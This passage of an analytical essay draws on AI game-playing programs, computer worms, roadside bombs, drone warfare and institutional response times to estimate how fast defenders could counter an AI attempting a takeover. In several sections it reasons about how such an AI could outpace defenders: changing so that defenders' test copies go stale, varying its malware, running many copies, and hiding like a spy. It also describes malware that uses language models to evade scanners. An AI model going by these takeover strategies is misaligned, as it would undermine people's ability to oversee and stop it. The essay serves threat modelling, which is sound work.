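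Five days after that match, the company opened OpenAI Five to the public. An earlier bot for one-on-one games had been exploitable, and OpenAI (2019) announced that it wanted to find out how exploitable OpenAI Five was. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported that the bot's learning was switched off for the event, so every team played the same version and teams repeated whatever had worked.

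The Dota 2 program OpenAI Five won 7,215 games against human players and lost 42. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count 3,193 opposing teams, of which 29 won at least once. Opponents gave up before the end in 3,140 of the program's wins, but it still won 99 percent of the remaining games. The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Players pooled their knowledge of the program's weaknesses, but nobody found an exploit that was easy to carry out.

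Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team won ten games. That is almost a quarter of the bot's losses, which suggests that at least one team had found a repeatable way to win. The event ended after three days, so it is unknown how many others would have copied it. Brown and Sandholm wrote that summer that people had learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs as they gained experience. They suggested this was because the programs' training did not guarantee an equilibrium.

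Poker programs come closer to one. Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, played four leading professionals in January 2017. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, it won by 147 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, a very large margin. Players can bet almost any number of dollars, which creates too many possibilities to calculate in advance, so Libratus had a prepared strategy for a limited set of bet sizes. Early in a hand, it treated any other bet as the nearest one on its list, and the professionals could look for sizes where this led to poor replies.

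Each night Libratus repaired some of these gaps. As Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, it picked bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any on its list. It calculated proper responses to them and added these to its strategy by morning. The repairs used about 3 million hours of processor time, half as much as calculating the original strategy took, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus*.

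Libratus used its opponents' attacks to find weaknesses in its own strategy, but its repairs would work against anyone. It did not try to exploit its opponents' mistakes. Tuomas Sandholm explained in Spice's *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (2017) that doing so would have left it open to exploitation if they changed their play. Nobody replayed the match without the repairs, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the win.

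Two years later Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, won without any such repairs. It played six-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee against losing. Thirteen professionals, who had each won more than a million dollars, took turns playing against it, five at a time, over 12 days and 10,000 hands. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could track Pluribus's habits. Pluribus won by an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation.

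Pluribus's strategy was fixed, but after the first round of betting it searched for a good move in each situation. During the search it assumed that each opponent might switch among four styles of play, which steered it away from moves that would work against only one style. It also worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets gave away little about its actual cards. Its designers had built in a response to opponents who adapt that didn't require it to remember anything about particular players.

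### What carries over to a takeover

Setting the main results side by side shows how much the opponents' practice mattered:

| Program | Did its strategy change between games? | Opponents' practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | No | Training against a frozen copy | Lost over 97% of games |
| Solly | No | A million training steps against frozen copies | Lost about 0.25 units a round |
| OpenAI Five | No | Three days of public games | Won 99.4% of games |
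| Pluribus | No | 10,000 hands shared among 13 professionals | Won |
| Libratus | Yes, overnight | 120,000 hands shared among four professionals | Won |

The poker programs also differed from KataGo in other ways, and were probably closer to perfect play. Even so, the opponents who could practise on a copy found weaknesses that strong human players had missed.

Defenders in a real campaign would get few attempts against the AI itself, and each failure could do serious damage. But if the AI came from a company that still had its weights, the company could test countermeasures on copies of it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. This gives the AI a reason to learn besides gaining new skills, because the defenders' copies go out of date once it changes. Notes could have a similar effect, because a copy without the AI's notes might behave differently. The tests would also be much less accurate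 than in Go, which a computer can reproduce exactly, because nobody can simulate how governments, companies and the public would react to an attempted takeover.

Real conflict also has no fixed list of moves. The equilibrium guarantee covers only the strategies the rules allow, and the regret bound covers only the tactics on the program's list. OpenAI faced a mild form of this problem because Dota 2's publisher kept changing the game. Over ten months, the company adjusted its program more than twenty times to changes in the game and in its own code, and continued training after each adjustment. One new version of the game came out eight days before the match against OG. A copy frozen a few months earlier would have met characters and items that no longer worked as they had in training. People resisting a takeover could change the rules far more drastically, for example by disconnecting networks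 or replacing the software the AI had learned to attack.

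## What became of computer worms that could not change?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. Its author sets its rules before releasing it, and it keeps following them while defenders analyze its code, patch the software it exploits and block its traffic. Even so, some worms infected most of the vulnerable machines before anyone responded. After that, defenders usually kept them from doing much more, but often failed to remove them.

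### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, model worms with an equation that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and I the number infected so far. Let β be the number of machines that each infected one infects per minute at the start, when nearly all of them are still uninfected. The number infected then grows at the rate

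dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

While I is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the number infected doubles every (ln 2)/β minutes. Growth slows once most of the machines a copy reaches already have the worm. The result is an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve:

I/N = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(t − T)))

Here t is the time and T is the moment when half the machines are infected.

Nobody fights back in this version. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, discuss an older epidemic model that includes removal. Suppose defenders clean or disconnect infected machines at a rate γ, so that each one spreads the worm for 1/γ minutes on average, and let S be the number of vulnerable machines not yet infected. Then

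dI/dt = βI × S/N − γI

The outbreak grows only while β × S/N is larger than γ. At the start S is almost equal to N, so if γ is larger than β, the worm dies out after a few infections. Zou and colleagues note that most new worms die out early because people act against them. If β is larger, defenders can still stop the outbreak by patching, or repairing the flaw before the worm arrives, which reduces S.

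### Morris and Code Red

At 18:00 on 2 November 1988, Robert Morris released the first harmful worm to spread widely. The first public warning came more than six and a half hours later. The worm infected several thousand machines. A network operator in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, a 2001 mailing-list discussion, put that at about a tenth of the internet. Programmers at several universities took the code apart and circulated fixes within days.

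Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that the company had patched on 26 June 2001. The first version appeared on 12 July and spread slowly, because a programming mistake made every copy try the same list of addresses. The worm could not correct the mistake itself, so a person had to write a version without it. That version began spreading on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and Brown in *Code-Red*.

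At midnight the copies, running on hundreds of thousands of hijacked machines, stopped spreading and began flooding the White House website with traffic, as their author had programmed them to. SpaceDaily reported that the attack failed because the webmaster had already moved the site to a different numeric address.

The code also contained the date of the next outbreak, 1 August, and the news media covered it widely. Yet in the last week of July the share of machines with the patch rose by only about 1.5 percent a day. On 1 August, Code Red infected about 275,000 machines in a day without needing a new tactic, because most owners had not yet installed the patch. The patched share rose from 32 to 64 percent only after this second outbreak.

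The number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes, so β was about 0.019 per minute. By the removal equation, defenders would have had to clean the average infected machine within 53 minutes to make the outbreak shrink from the start. If cleaning had taken a day, owners would have had to patch about 96 percent of the vulnerable machines beforehand for the outbreak to fail. Slower efforts still had some effect. Zou and colleagues estimate that by the evening of 19 July the worm had infected about 60 percent of the vulnerable machines online. In a model without countermeasures or network congestion, it would have infected almost all of them.

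### Slammer's ten minutes

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, using a flaw in Microsoft database software that Microsoft had patched about six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000.

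A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that β is 0.693/8.5 per second, or about 4.9 per minute. If one machine out of 75,000 is infected at the start, the logistic curve reaches a share i of them after

t = (1/β) × ln[74,999 × i/(1 − i)]

For 90 percent, this is 13.4/4.9, or about 2 minutes 45 seconds. The real worm took longer because it got in its own way. After about three minutes its copies were sending out 55 million probes a second, more than many networks could carry, and growth slowed. (The study also gives a rate of seven new infections per copy per minute and treats it as equivalent to 8.5 seconds. In the equation, seven a minute means doubling every 5.9 seconds, which would make the worm faster still.)

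By the same formula, the worm would have reached 1 percent of the machines after 81 seconds, so defenders could have held it to that level only with a perfect block working everywhere by then. Cleaning alone would have worked only if the average infected machine had stayed infected for less than 12 seconds.

The response was quick by human standards. Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was easy because the worm used a channel that few people needed. The blocks relieved the networks but came too late to limit the infection. By then the flood of traffic had led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures, although the worm contained no instructions to damage anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) points out that a more sophisticated worm could have gone quiet after infecting everything, leaving 75,000 machines ready for later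 use. Many owners might never have found out that their machines were infected.

### One fix for every copy

If a worm's code never changes, a filter that recognises one copy can recognise every copy. Moore and colleagues measured this advantage in simulations of a worm like Code Red, assuming that every network could act on a warning at once. Defenders who filtered for the worm's code could hold it to 1 percent of vulnerable machines if they reacted within two hours. If they had to block infected machines one address at a time, they had only 20 minutes. A worm that altered its code in every copy could force them to block addresses, so in the simulation variation alone would have given defenders an hour and forty minutes less to react. Against a worm ten times as fast, they could hold it to 10 percent by reacting within 18 minutes with a filter, or within three minutes by blocking addresses.

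These figures are optimistic for the defenders. When only the 100 largest internet providers filtered traffic in the simulation, 0.3 percent of the routes between networks stayed open. A fast enough worm could still infect a tenth of the machines through those routes, however quickly the providers reacted.

Identical copies can also share a fatal weakness. On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began locking people's files and demanding payment, and within days it had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Each copy first checked whether a certain web address was active, and shut down if it was. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address in the code that day and registered it for about ten dollars, not knowing that this would stop the worm. New infections soon declined. Other people released altered versions in the following days, but the original copies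 could not remove the check from their own code.

### Conficker, a worm whose author kept changing it

Conficker's author, whom nobody has publicly identified, released five main versions in under five months. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how the versions followed the defenders' moves. Microsoft had issued an urgent patch in October 2008, but by one estimate 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it in January. The worm turned infected machines into a botnet, a network of computers that someone else can control remotely. Every day the machines contacted 250 new web addresses, any of which the author could use to send them instructions or a new version.

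Researchers worked out the daily lists and began registering the addresses before the author could. The security company FireEye had tried this a few months earlier against another botnet, Srizbi, and it had worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford it. This time the defenders got the registration fees waived. Microsoft, the companies that run the main internet domains, academics and others formed the Conficker Working Group. When the group went public on 12 February 2009, every address for the next ten days was already registered, but a new version of the worm appeared four days later.

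| Version | First seen | What defenders had done | What the author changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | Released a patch | First version |
| B | 29 December 2008 | Cut off an outside file that A relied on | Built the file in; added ways to spread; disabled antivirus programs |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | Begun blocking the daily addresses | Added a way to update without them |
| C | Late February 2009 | Registered addresses days ahead | Raised the daily list to 50,000; let infected machines update each other |
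| E | 7 April 2009 | Brought in most of the 100-plus national registries | Installed fake antivirus software for about four weeks |

The group had less than three weeks to arrange to block 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 countries, and largely succeeded. But members missed one address on 10 March and another on 17 March, and more machines moved to version C each time.

By the end, the author had moved nearly a million machines to version C, where the group's blocks no longer cut them off. Their only known use was to push fake antivirus software, apparently for a criminal group. *Conficker Summary and Review*, from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, records that version E then removed itself in May but left the machine-to-machine network in place. The defenders had kept the author from commanding most of the botnet but had not cleaned it up. A year after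 the first release, versions A and B were still on between five and thirteen million computers, and the number was not falling. Version C fell from over a million internet addresses in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) still referred to millions of infected machines.

So the old versions survived on far more machines than the new one. Version C mainly reached computers that already had Conficker, and its purpose was to keep them under the author's control, so its smaller numbers don't mean that changing was a mistake. The worm could stay on neglected computers without changing, but the author had to keep adapting to use them. It is less clear how much the defenders' success proves, since the Rendon Group remarks that the author did not seem to try very hard and may have been scared off by the attention.

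### Shai-Hulud and malware that uses language models

The worms of 2025 and 2026 have mostly spread through packages, which are shared code that programmers build into their own software. Shai-Hulud first appeared in September 2025 on npm, the main public package library for JavaScript. It steals the passwords and digital keys of programmers who install an infected package, then uses them to infect the packages those programmers maintain. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes the 2026 waves as repeating this pattern, which requires no work from the attacker after the first break-in.

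The pattern has kept working. In August 2026, *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) traced a wave across hundreds of packages to a single compromised account. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* give very different package counts for one outbreak that month. The two billion figure is the packages' normal monthly traffic, so it indicates the worm's potential reach rather than its actual reach.

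Defences that should have caught these attacks sometimes didn't. A package can have a certificate of provenance, which records where and how it was built, but Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found ten malicious releases with valid certificates. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in September a version of the worm that researchers had already documented returned after 111 days and got past npm's malware scanning. Code Red's second outbreak had also succeeded with code that defenders already knew about.

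One version did respond to defenders. The usual first step after a theft of digital keys is to cancel them. In the October 2026 attack on a package called Tensorlake, cancelling them caused the worm to delete the victim's files, according to *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026). The worm learned nothing during the attack. Its author had predicted the standard countermeasure and programmed the response in advance, which works only as long as defenders follow the standard order of steps.

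A few malicious programs have queried a language model while running, including two that Google's threat intelligence team described in November 2025. PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian state hackers used in Ukraine, had a model generate its commands for collecting files instead of containing them. PROMPTFLUX, which was still experimental, had Google's Gemini model rewrite its code to get past antivirus scanners. One version did this every hour, regardless of what defenders did. That would defeat a filter that recognises exact copies, but it would not find a new way in after someone had patched the old one.

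### How much is a frozen model like a worm?

Most machines that stayed infected with worms for years were ones that nobody maintained. Conficker lasted longest where pirated copies of Windows were common and owners did not install updates. An AI trying to take over would need things that people watch closely and would fight to get back, such as data centres, money and weapons. The survival of worms is therefore weak evidence that an attacker unable to adapt could keep power, although Slammer is good evidence that such an attacker can strike before people respond.

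Worms are also close to scripts, the most rigid kind of frozen system. A general model with fixed weights could write a different program for each target and try another when one failed. A filter for one of those programs might miss the rest. But the model's copies would all share the same weights, so a trick that worked on one might work on all of them, much as a single web address stopped WannaCry.

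The strongest AI models are also much larger than a worm. Slammer's code took up 376 bytes, less than a short email, and could run on any machine with the flaw. These models need racks of specialised chips, so they could not be hidden on 75,000 office computers. Such a model would more likely stay in a few data centres and send out ordinary malware, much as Conficker's author sent out that worm.

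The first version of Conficker combined methods already familiar from other malware, so an AI model could have known them from training. But version B used an encryption technique that researchers had published only about ten weeks earlier. A model trained before then would have had to read about the technique during the campaign and use it correctly from the text alone.

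## How quickly do armies counter a new weapon or tactic?

Armies have taken between a few weeks and several years to counter a new weapon. The time depends partly on what counts as a counter, since one unit may find something that works long before the rest of the army has it. The wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine give the best-documented recent examples. Unlike most computer worms, the weapons in these wars had makers who kept changing them.

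### Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

The first roadside bombs of the Iraq war exploded in 2003, according to Nextgov's *The hidden killers* (2007). The American, British and Australian armies had all faced hidden explosives in earlier conflicts, but none arrived in Iraq with a mature defence. Smith's *Improvised Explosive Devices in Iraq, 2003-09* (2011) treats the next six years as one complete cycle of surprise and response.

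Within those six years, each side countered the other many times. When insurgents began setting off bombs by radio, US forces fitted vehicles with jammers that drowned out the signal. By October 2008, troops had been using jammers for five years, with frequent new models, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2008). The latest model cost about $77,000 and could be reprogrammed. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Pentagon spent $2.3 billion on one jammer programme and that insurgents switched to other kinds of trigger.

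Other bombs went off under a vehicle's weight. Troops pushed a roller ahead of the vehicle to set these bombs off early, and the bomb-makers then rearranged them so that the roller no longer protected the vehicle. Trebbi and colleagues date this whole exchange to 2006 and 2007.

Better vehicles took longer, although they needed no new invention. The Pentagon had known about mine-resistant vehicles for years before the invasion but had not bought them for this kind of war. Starting in 2007, four years after the first bombs, the US allocated about $50 billion to them.

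### What the spending achieved

The American effort against improvised explosive devices (IEDs) grew from a 12-person army task force into the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), with about 3,600 staff. The Pentagon set up JIEDDO in early 2006, after attacks in Iraq had risen from 5,607 in 2004 to 10,953 in 2005, according to OODA Loop's *The Evolution of Improvised Explosive Devices*. JIEDDO had received about $6 billion by mid-2007, and StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2011) put total US spending at $17 billion over eight years.

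Most bombs killed no soldiers. Of about 86,000 bombs that exploded or were found in Iraq between 2003 and 2009, about 1,200, or one in 72, killed at least one American soldier. StrategyPage's 2008 figure was nearly 40 bombs for each American killed, which is compatible if each fatal bomb killed just under two people on average. In Afghanistan in 2010, more than 9,000 bombs killed 368 coalition troops, about one death for every 24 bombs, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *JIEDDO the Manhattan Project that bombed*.

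The effect of the money in Iraq is hard to separate from everything else that changed there. JIEDDO reported in 2008 that effective attacks in Iraq had fallen for a second year, and that it now delivered new equipment in months instead of years. Troops had once come across 60 to 80 armour-piercing bombs a month, but later only 12 to 20. JIEDDO's director, quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, gave some of the credit to technology, but also credited better security in the country, raids on the groups planting the bombs, and suppliers who had backed off. The US had also sent more troops in 2007.

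Afghanistan provides a clearer test, because Trebbi and colleagues had military records of individual bombs from 2006 to 2014. Of about 80,000 bombs that insurgents planted, 46 percent exploded and troops neutralised the rest. The US was spending roughly $4 billion a year on research and development to counter the bombs, yet a bomb was as likely to explode in 2014 as in 2006, and those that exploded were about as harmful to coalition troops.

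The money may still have helped. In Trebbi and colleagues' model, A is the attackers' capability, D is the defenders', and a bomb succeeds with probability A/(A + D). If both are 10, half the bombs succeed. If only the defenders improve, to 20, a third do. If the attackers then also reach 20, the rate returns to a half, but without the defenders' spending it would have risen to two thirds.

The attackers' capability in period *t* is

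Aₜ = αAₜ₋₁ + γDₜ₋₁ + Iₜ

Here α is the share of capability that carries over from the previous period, and I is new investment. The middle term is what insurgents learn by studying the troops' equipment, and γ is how much they gain from each unit of it. The troops learn from the insurgents in the same way, at a rate ρ. In a two-period version, the bombs' success rate stays constant if ρ/γ equals the square of the ratio of the troops' resources to the insurgents'. If the troops have ten times the resources, the insurgents can keep their success rate steady while learning only a hundredth as efficiently, because they have much more equipment to learn from.

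A bomb-disposal officer writing in War on the Rocks came to a similar view from experience. The new equipment made each encounter less dangerous, but it became more expensive as the bombs got cheaper, and the bomb-makers kept the initiative.

### The escalation curve

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, tried to describe this contest with a single formula. They looked at each province of Iraq and Afghanistan separately and listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier. If τ₁ is the interval between the first two such days, the *n*th interval is roughly

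τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

If the first interval is 100 days and b is 0.5, the tenth is 100/√10, or about 32 days, and the hundredth is 10 days. The first ten intervals take about 500 days, half as long as they would if every interval lasted 100 days.

Johnson and colleagues explain the curve as a race between the insurgents and the army. After each fatal day, the insurgents' lead has an equal chance of going up or down by one step, so after *n* fatal days its typical size is √n. If attacks become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the intervals between them shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which gives b = 0.5. If the army never catches up, the lead grows steadily and b is 1. If the army counters every advance at once, b is about 0. The measured values were widely scattered around 0.5. In Iraq, the intervals began to lengthen again around the time of the 2007 troop increase, making b negative.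 The team left this later period out of its main comparison.

They also found that provinces with a long first interval sped up fastest, and proposed a way to predict b from that interval alone:

b = 0.91 × log₁₀ τ₁ − 1.25

If the first interval is 100 days, the formula gives b = 0.57 and a tenth interval of about 27 days. It also implies that every province reaches an interval of about 24 days at around its thirteenth fatal day, however long its first interval was. Part of this regularity may come from the way the curves were fitted. Each curve is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and an error that makes the line start too high also tends to make it too steep.

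The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011) pointed out that the data covered only bombs that killed American soldiers, about 1.4 percent of the bombs in Iraq. The model also leaves out civilians, although both sides were competing for their support, and the team hardly tested rival explanations. A blog post, *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, objected that fitting a curve to past attacks is not the same as predicting new ones. Johnson and colleagues did predict fatal days in three provinces using a line fitted to the other provinces, and the results were fairly close, but three examples are a weak test. JIEDDO, which had an interest in such a tool, helped pay for the research.

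The objection that matters most for AI is that the curve may have nothing to do with learning. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, studied 910 groups and found that the median wait after a group's first attack was 124 days. By the twelfth attack it was 35 days, and by the twenty-fifth 21. A curve that starts at 124 days with b = 0.5 gives 36 and 25, so the pattern is much the same. (Their own fitted exponent is about 1, in a model that allows for the one-day limit of the data.)

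They attribute the acceleration to attacks attracting recruits, who form new cells. Each cell plans attacks no faster than before, but more cells are working at once. Their simulation reproduces the acceleration even though neither side in it learns and the government never responds.

Clauset and Gleditsch thought that human planning limited the number of attacks, and that even cyberattacks would probably not scale up without advances in general AI. If they are right, an AI with frozen weights could attack more often just by running more copies. More frequent attacks are not necessarily deadlier, though. A group's first deadly attack killed an average of 6.7 people, compared with 5.1 for groups with more than a hundred attacks behind them.

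### The Excalibur shell

After Russia's opening assault on Ukraine failed in 2022, the war became a long one in which both sides kept changing their weapons. Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers partly by GPS, is the clearest case of a weapon that could not change during the war. US units in Afghanistan had fired 115 of the shells by October 2010 with 87 percent reliability, according to *Excalibur*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. Unlike the insurgents there, Russia had equipment that could block the GPS signals.

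Accounts differ on how quickly the shells became less effective. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that 70 percent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, and only 6 percent did six weeks later. In the same statement, quoted in Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), he said a new weapon's peak lasts only about two weeks. Confidential Ukrainian assessments describe a slower fall. They put the success rate at over 50 percent in early 2023, according to TurDef's *U.S. weapons lose effectiveness against Russian jamming*. It then fell below 10 percent "over a period of months", according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal.

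The two accounts may cover different periods or define a hit differently. The Ukrainian figures have a better-described basis, because they came from people who watched where the shells landed. In both accounts, the success rate ended up below 10 percent. By Patt's numbers, Ukraine went from needing fewer than two shells per hit to about 17. Two artillery commanders told The New York Times that the army had stopped using the weapons because of the jamming (*Some U.S. Weapons Stymied by Russian Jamming in Ukraine*).

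Jamming also worked against other weapons that relied on GPS. American guided rockets became less accurate, and RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* describes leaked documents suggesting that some guided bombs were missing their targets. An attacker with four weapons that share one guidance signal may therefore have only one tactic for the defender to counter.

Excalibur fits the argument about frozen AI well, but only for the more rigid kinds of system. The shell corrects its course in flight, but it can't adjust for what happened to the shells fired the day before. Ukraine's artillery crews could take those results into account. They had to ask the US to upgrade the guidance software, but they could stop firing the shell and use something else.

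### Drones in Ukraine

Both armies also jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. One answer is the fibre-optic drone, which trails a thin cable instead of using radio, so there is no radio signal to jam. These made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*). Armies had already used the same idea for decades to steer anti-tank missiles through wires.

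The dates are clearer for Russia's long-range attack drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine began using interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, in 2025 and greatly increased their numbers in the spring of 2026. Interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 percent between February and March. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week in May, but its attacks then declined noticeably.

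Russia then began using jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of Russian drones that Ukraine stopped began to fall. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that the jets' speed cut the time mobile gun crews had to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Ukraine could still shoot the jets down with missiles, but Vivdych (2026) explains in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that they threatened to defeat the cheap defences that let Ukraine save missiles for other targets.

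Ukrainian companies had faster interceptors working by early September, but only in small numbers. A military spokesperson quoted in *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale* (Mukhina, 2026) considered mass production the harder step. Later that month, one new model was approaching mass production after shooting down its first jet drones. By late October, some units reported stopping about 80 percent of the jet drones, according to *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (Euronews, 2026). *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) gives a national rate of 77.4 percent in early December, compared with 50–60 percent at the start of the summer.

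The share of jet drones getting through roughly halved in six months. Russia could cancel out that gain by launching twice as many, without inventing anything.

The reported times vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Contest | What the time covers | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weapons in general | Peak effectiveness | About 2 weeks | Patt, March 2024, quoted by Isegoria |
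| Excalibur and jamming | Fall to below 10 percent hits | 6 weeks | Patt, March 2024, quoted by Isegoria |
| Excalibur and jamming | Fall to below 10 percent hits | Months | Ukrainian assessments, reported in May 2024 by the Sun Journal |
| Jet drones and interceptors | Mass use to 77 percent stopped | About 6 months | Harasym and colleagues, October 2026; Muchitsch, December 2026 |
| Weight-triggered bombs and rollers | Countermeasure and the bomb-makers' reply | Within 2006–07 | Trebbi and colleagues, 2017 |
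| Roadside bombs in Iraq | First surprise to full response | 6 years | Smith, 2011 |

Jamming an existing signal took weeks or months, while building and distributing new machines took half a year or more. An attacker who used ten unrelated tactics one after another would last about 14 months if each worked for six weeks, and five years if each worked for six months.

### What each side needed in order to adapt

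Both sides needed to know what was working. Insurgents could see whether a bomb had gone off and study the jammers and vehicles that passed them every day. The Americans had far more money but often worse information about their own efforts. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that nobody had a complete list of the projects against roadside bombs, so different parts of the military risked paying for the same work twice. A veteran quoted by the Center for Public Integrity said his unit in Afghanistan received dogs that had not been trained to smell the main ingredient of the local bombs.

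Copies of a frozen model could do well here. If one copy failed, it could write down what happened, and every other copy could read the note within minutes. But the note's usefulness would depend on whether it explained the failure correctly. A crew that sees a shell miss may not know whether the cause was jamming, a faulty part or bad aim. If one copy guessed wrong, the others would tend to make the same mistake because they have the same weights.

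Someone also had to turn the reports into a new design. *Road Hazards Countering IEDs in Iraq*, in Microwave Journal, cites an engineer at a jammer company who said the biggest challenge was how fast the threat changed and how fast the military had to react. Reprogrammable jammers helped because troops did not need a new machine for every change. Excalibur's users were in Ukraine, but the people who could change its guidance were in the US. An AI that writes software could be both user and engineer, and might revise a program the same day it failed.

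Whether a frozen model would know enough to do this depends on how new the countermeasure has to be. Insurgents who switched triggers chose from existing methods, and fibre-optic drones revived an old way of steering. A model could have learned about such methods in training and would only have to recognise when to use them. The faster interceptors also needed test flights and repeated changes to real machines, which reading could not replace.

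Materials were a separate problem. The insurgents' bombs cost between five and several hundred dollars and used parts anyone could buy, but the same veteran said his unit's jammers were usually broken. Ukraine depended on American satellite services, and restrictions on them in the autumn of 2026 threatened its progress against the jets. An AI would not gain more drones, spare parts or electricity by running more copies of itself. The defenders would probably control many of these supplies at the start of a takeover attempt.

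Finally, people needed permission to change. Smith concludes that senior leaders were decisive, because the organisation, budget and equipment changed only after those leaders recognised the surprise. Insurgent cells had no purchasing rules to follow, and a group of AI copies would have none either, unless their plan required human institutions to cooperate.

### Fixed methods that kept working

Some fighters did well without changing their weapons or tactics because their opponents could not find a good countermeasure. Trebbi and colleagues note that the Irish Republican Army went years without developing a new bomb timer because the commercial one it used was widely available and hard for the security forces to trace.

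Others could not counter a weapon directly but adapted to it. Militants under attack from American drones had no air defences, so they could not stop the strikes. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) cites evidence that they used vehicles less after 2011, when strikes on vehicles peaked. They needed no new technology for this, but they had to notice what the drones were hitting.

An old weapon can also remain useful after defenders have learned to stop most attacks with it. In the autumn of 2026, Russia again increased its attacks with ordinary propeller drones, so Ukraine had to maintain its defences against them while it built new ones against jet-powered drones.

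## How quickly do institutions respond to an attack they have not seen before?

Armies at war know that they have an enemy. A company, health agency or regulator facing a new kind of attack has to discover that first. It then has to work out what is happening, decide what to do and get the remedy to everyone who needs it. The countermeasure cycle is roughly the sum of these stages:

total time = detection + understanding + decision + spread

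If one stage takes up a share f of the total and becomes k times faster, the new total is the old one multiplied by

1 − f + f/k

Suppose a response takes 100 days, and spreading the remedy accounts for 80 of them. Cutting the other stages to nothing would save 20 days, but spreading the remedy twice as fast would save 40. The total response time depends mostly on the slowest stage, and which stage is slowest differs between computer security, medicine and law.

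### Finding intruders

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, measures how long intruders stay inside a network before anyone notices. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the median at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans working in companies' IT jobs. Some spies who used a program called BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep network logs for only 90 days, so by the time they noticed the break-in, they could no longer tell how the intruders had got in.

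A gang that wants a ransom eventually has to reveal itself, but a spy can stay hidden, and an AI preparing a takeover would have the same reasons to hide as a spy. The published medians probably also make defenders look faster than they are, because they exclude intruders who haven't been discovered. In 2025, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's cases and were told by someone else in the rest.

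### Repairing flaws

Intruders most often get in by exploiting a software flaw. In 2018 attackers started using a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2025 they started an average of about seven days before the patch came out. These averages cover only flaws that attackers used, which are a small minority.

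Estimates of how long owners take to install patches range from nine days to about three months:

- **9 days** is the median time from finding a flaw on a machine to closing it. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives this figure from more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys contributed to Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. The records cover flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as already in use by attackers.
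- **43 days** is the average time to full repair in the same Verizon report, up from 32 a year earlier, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.
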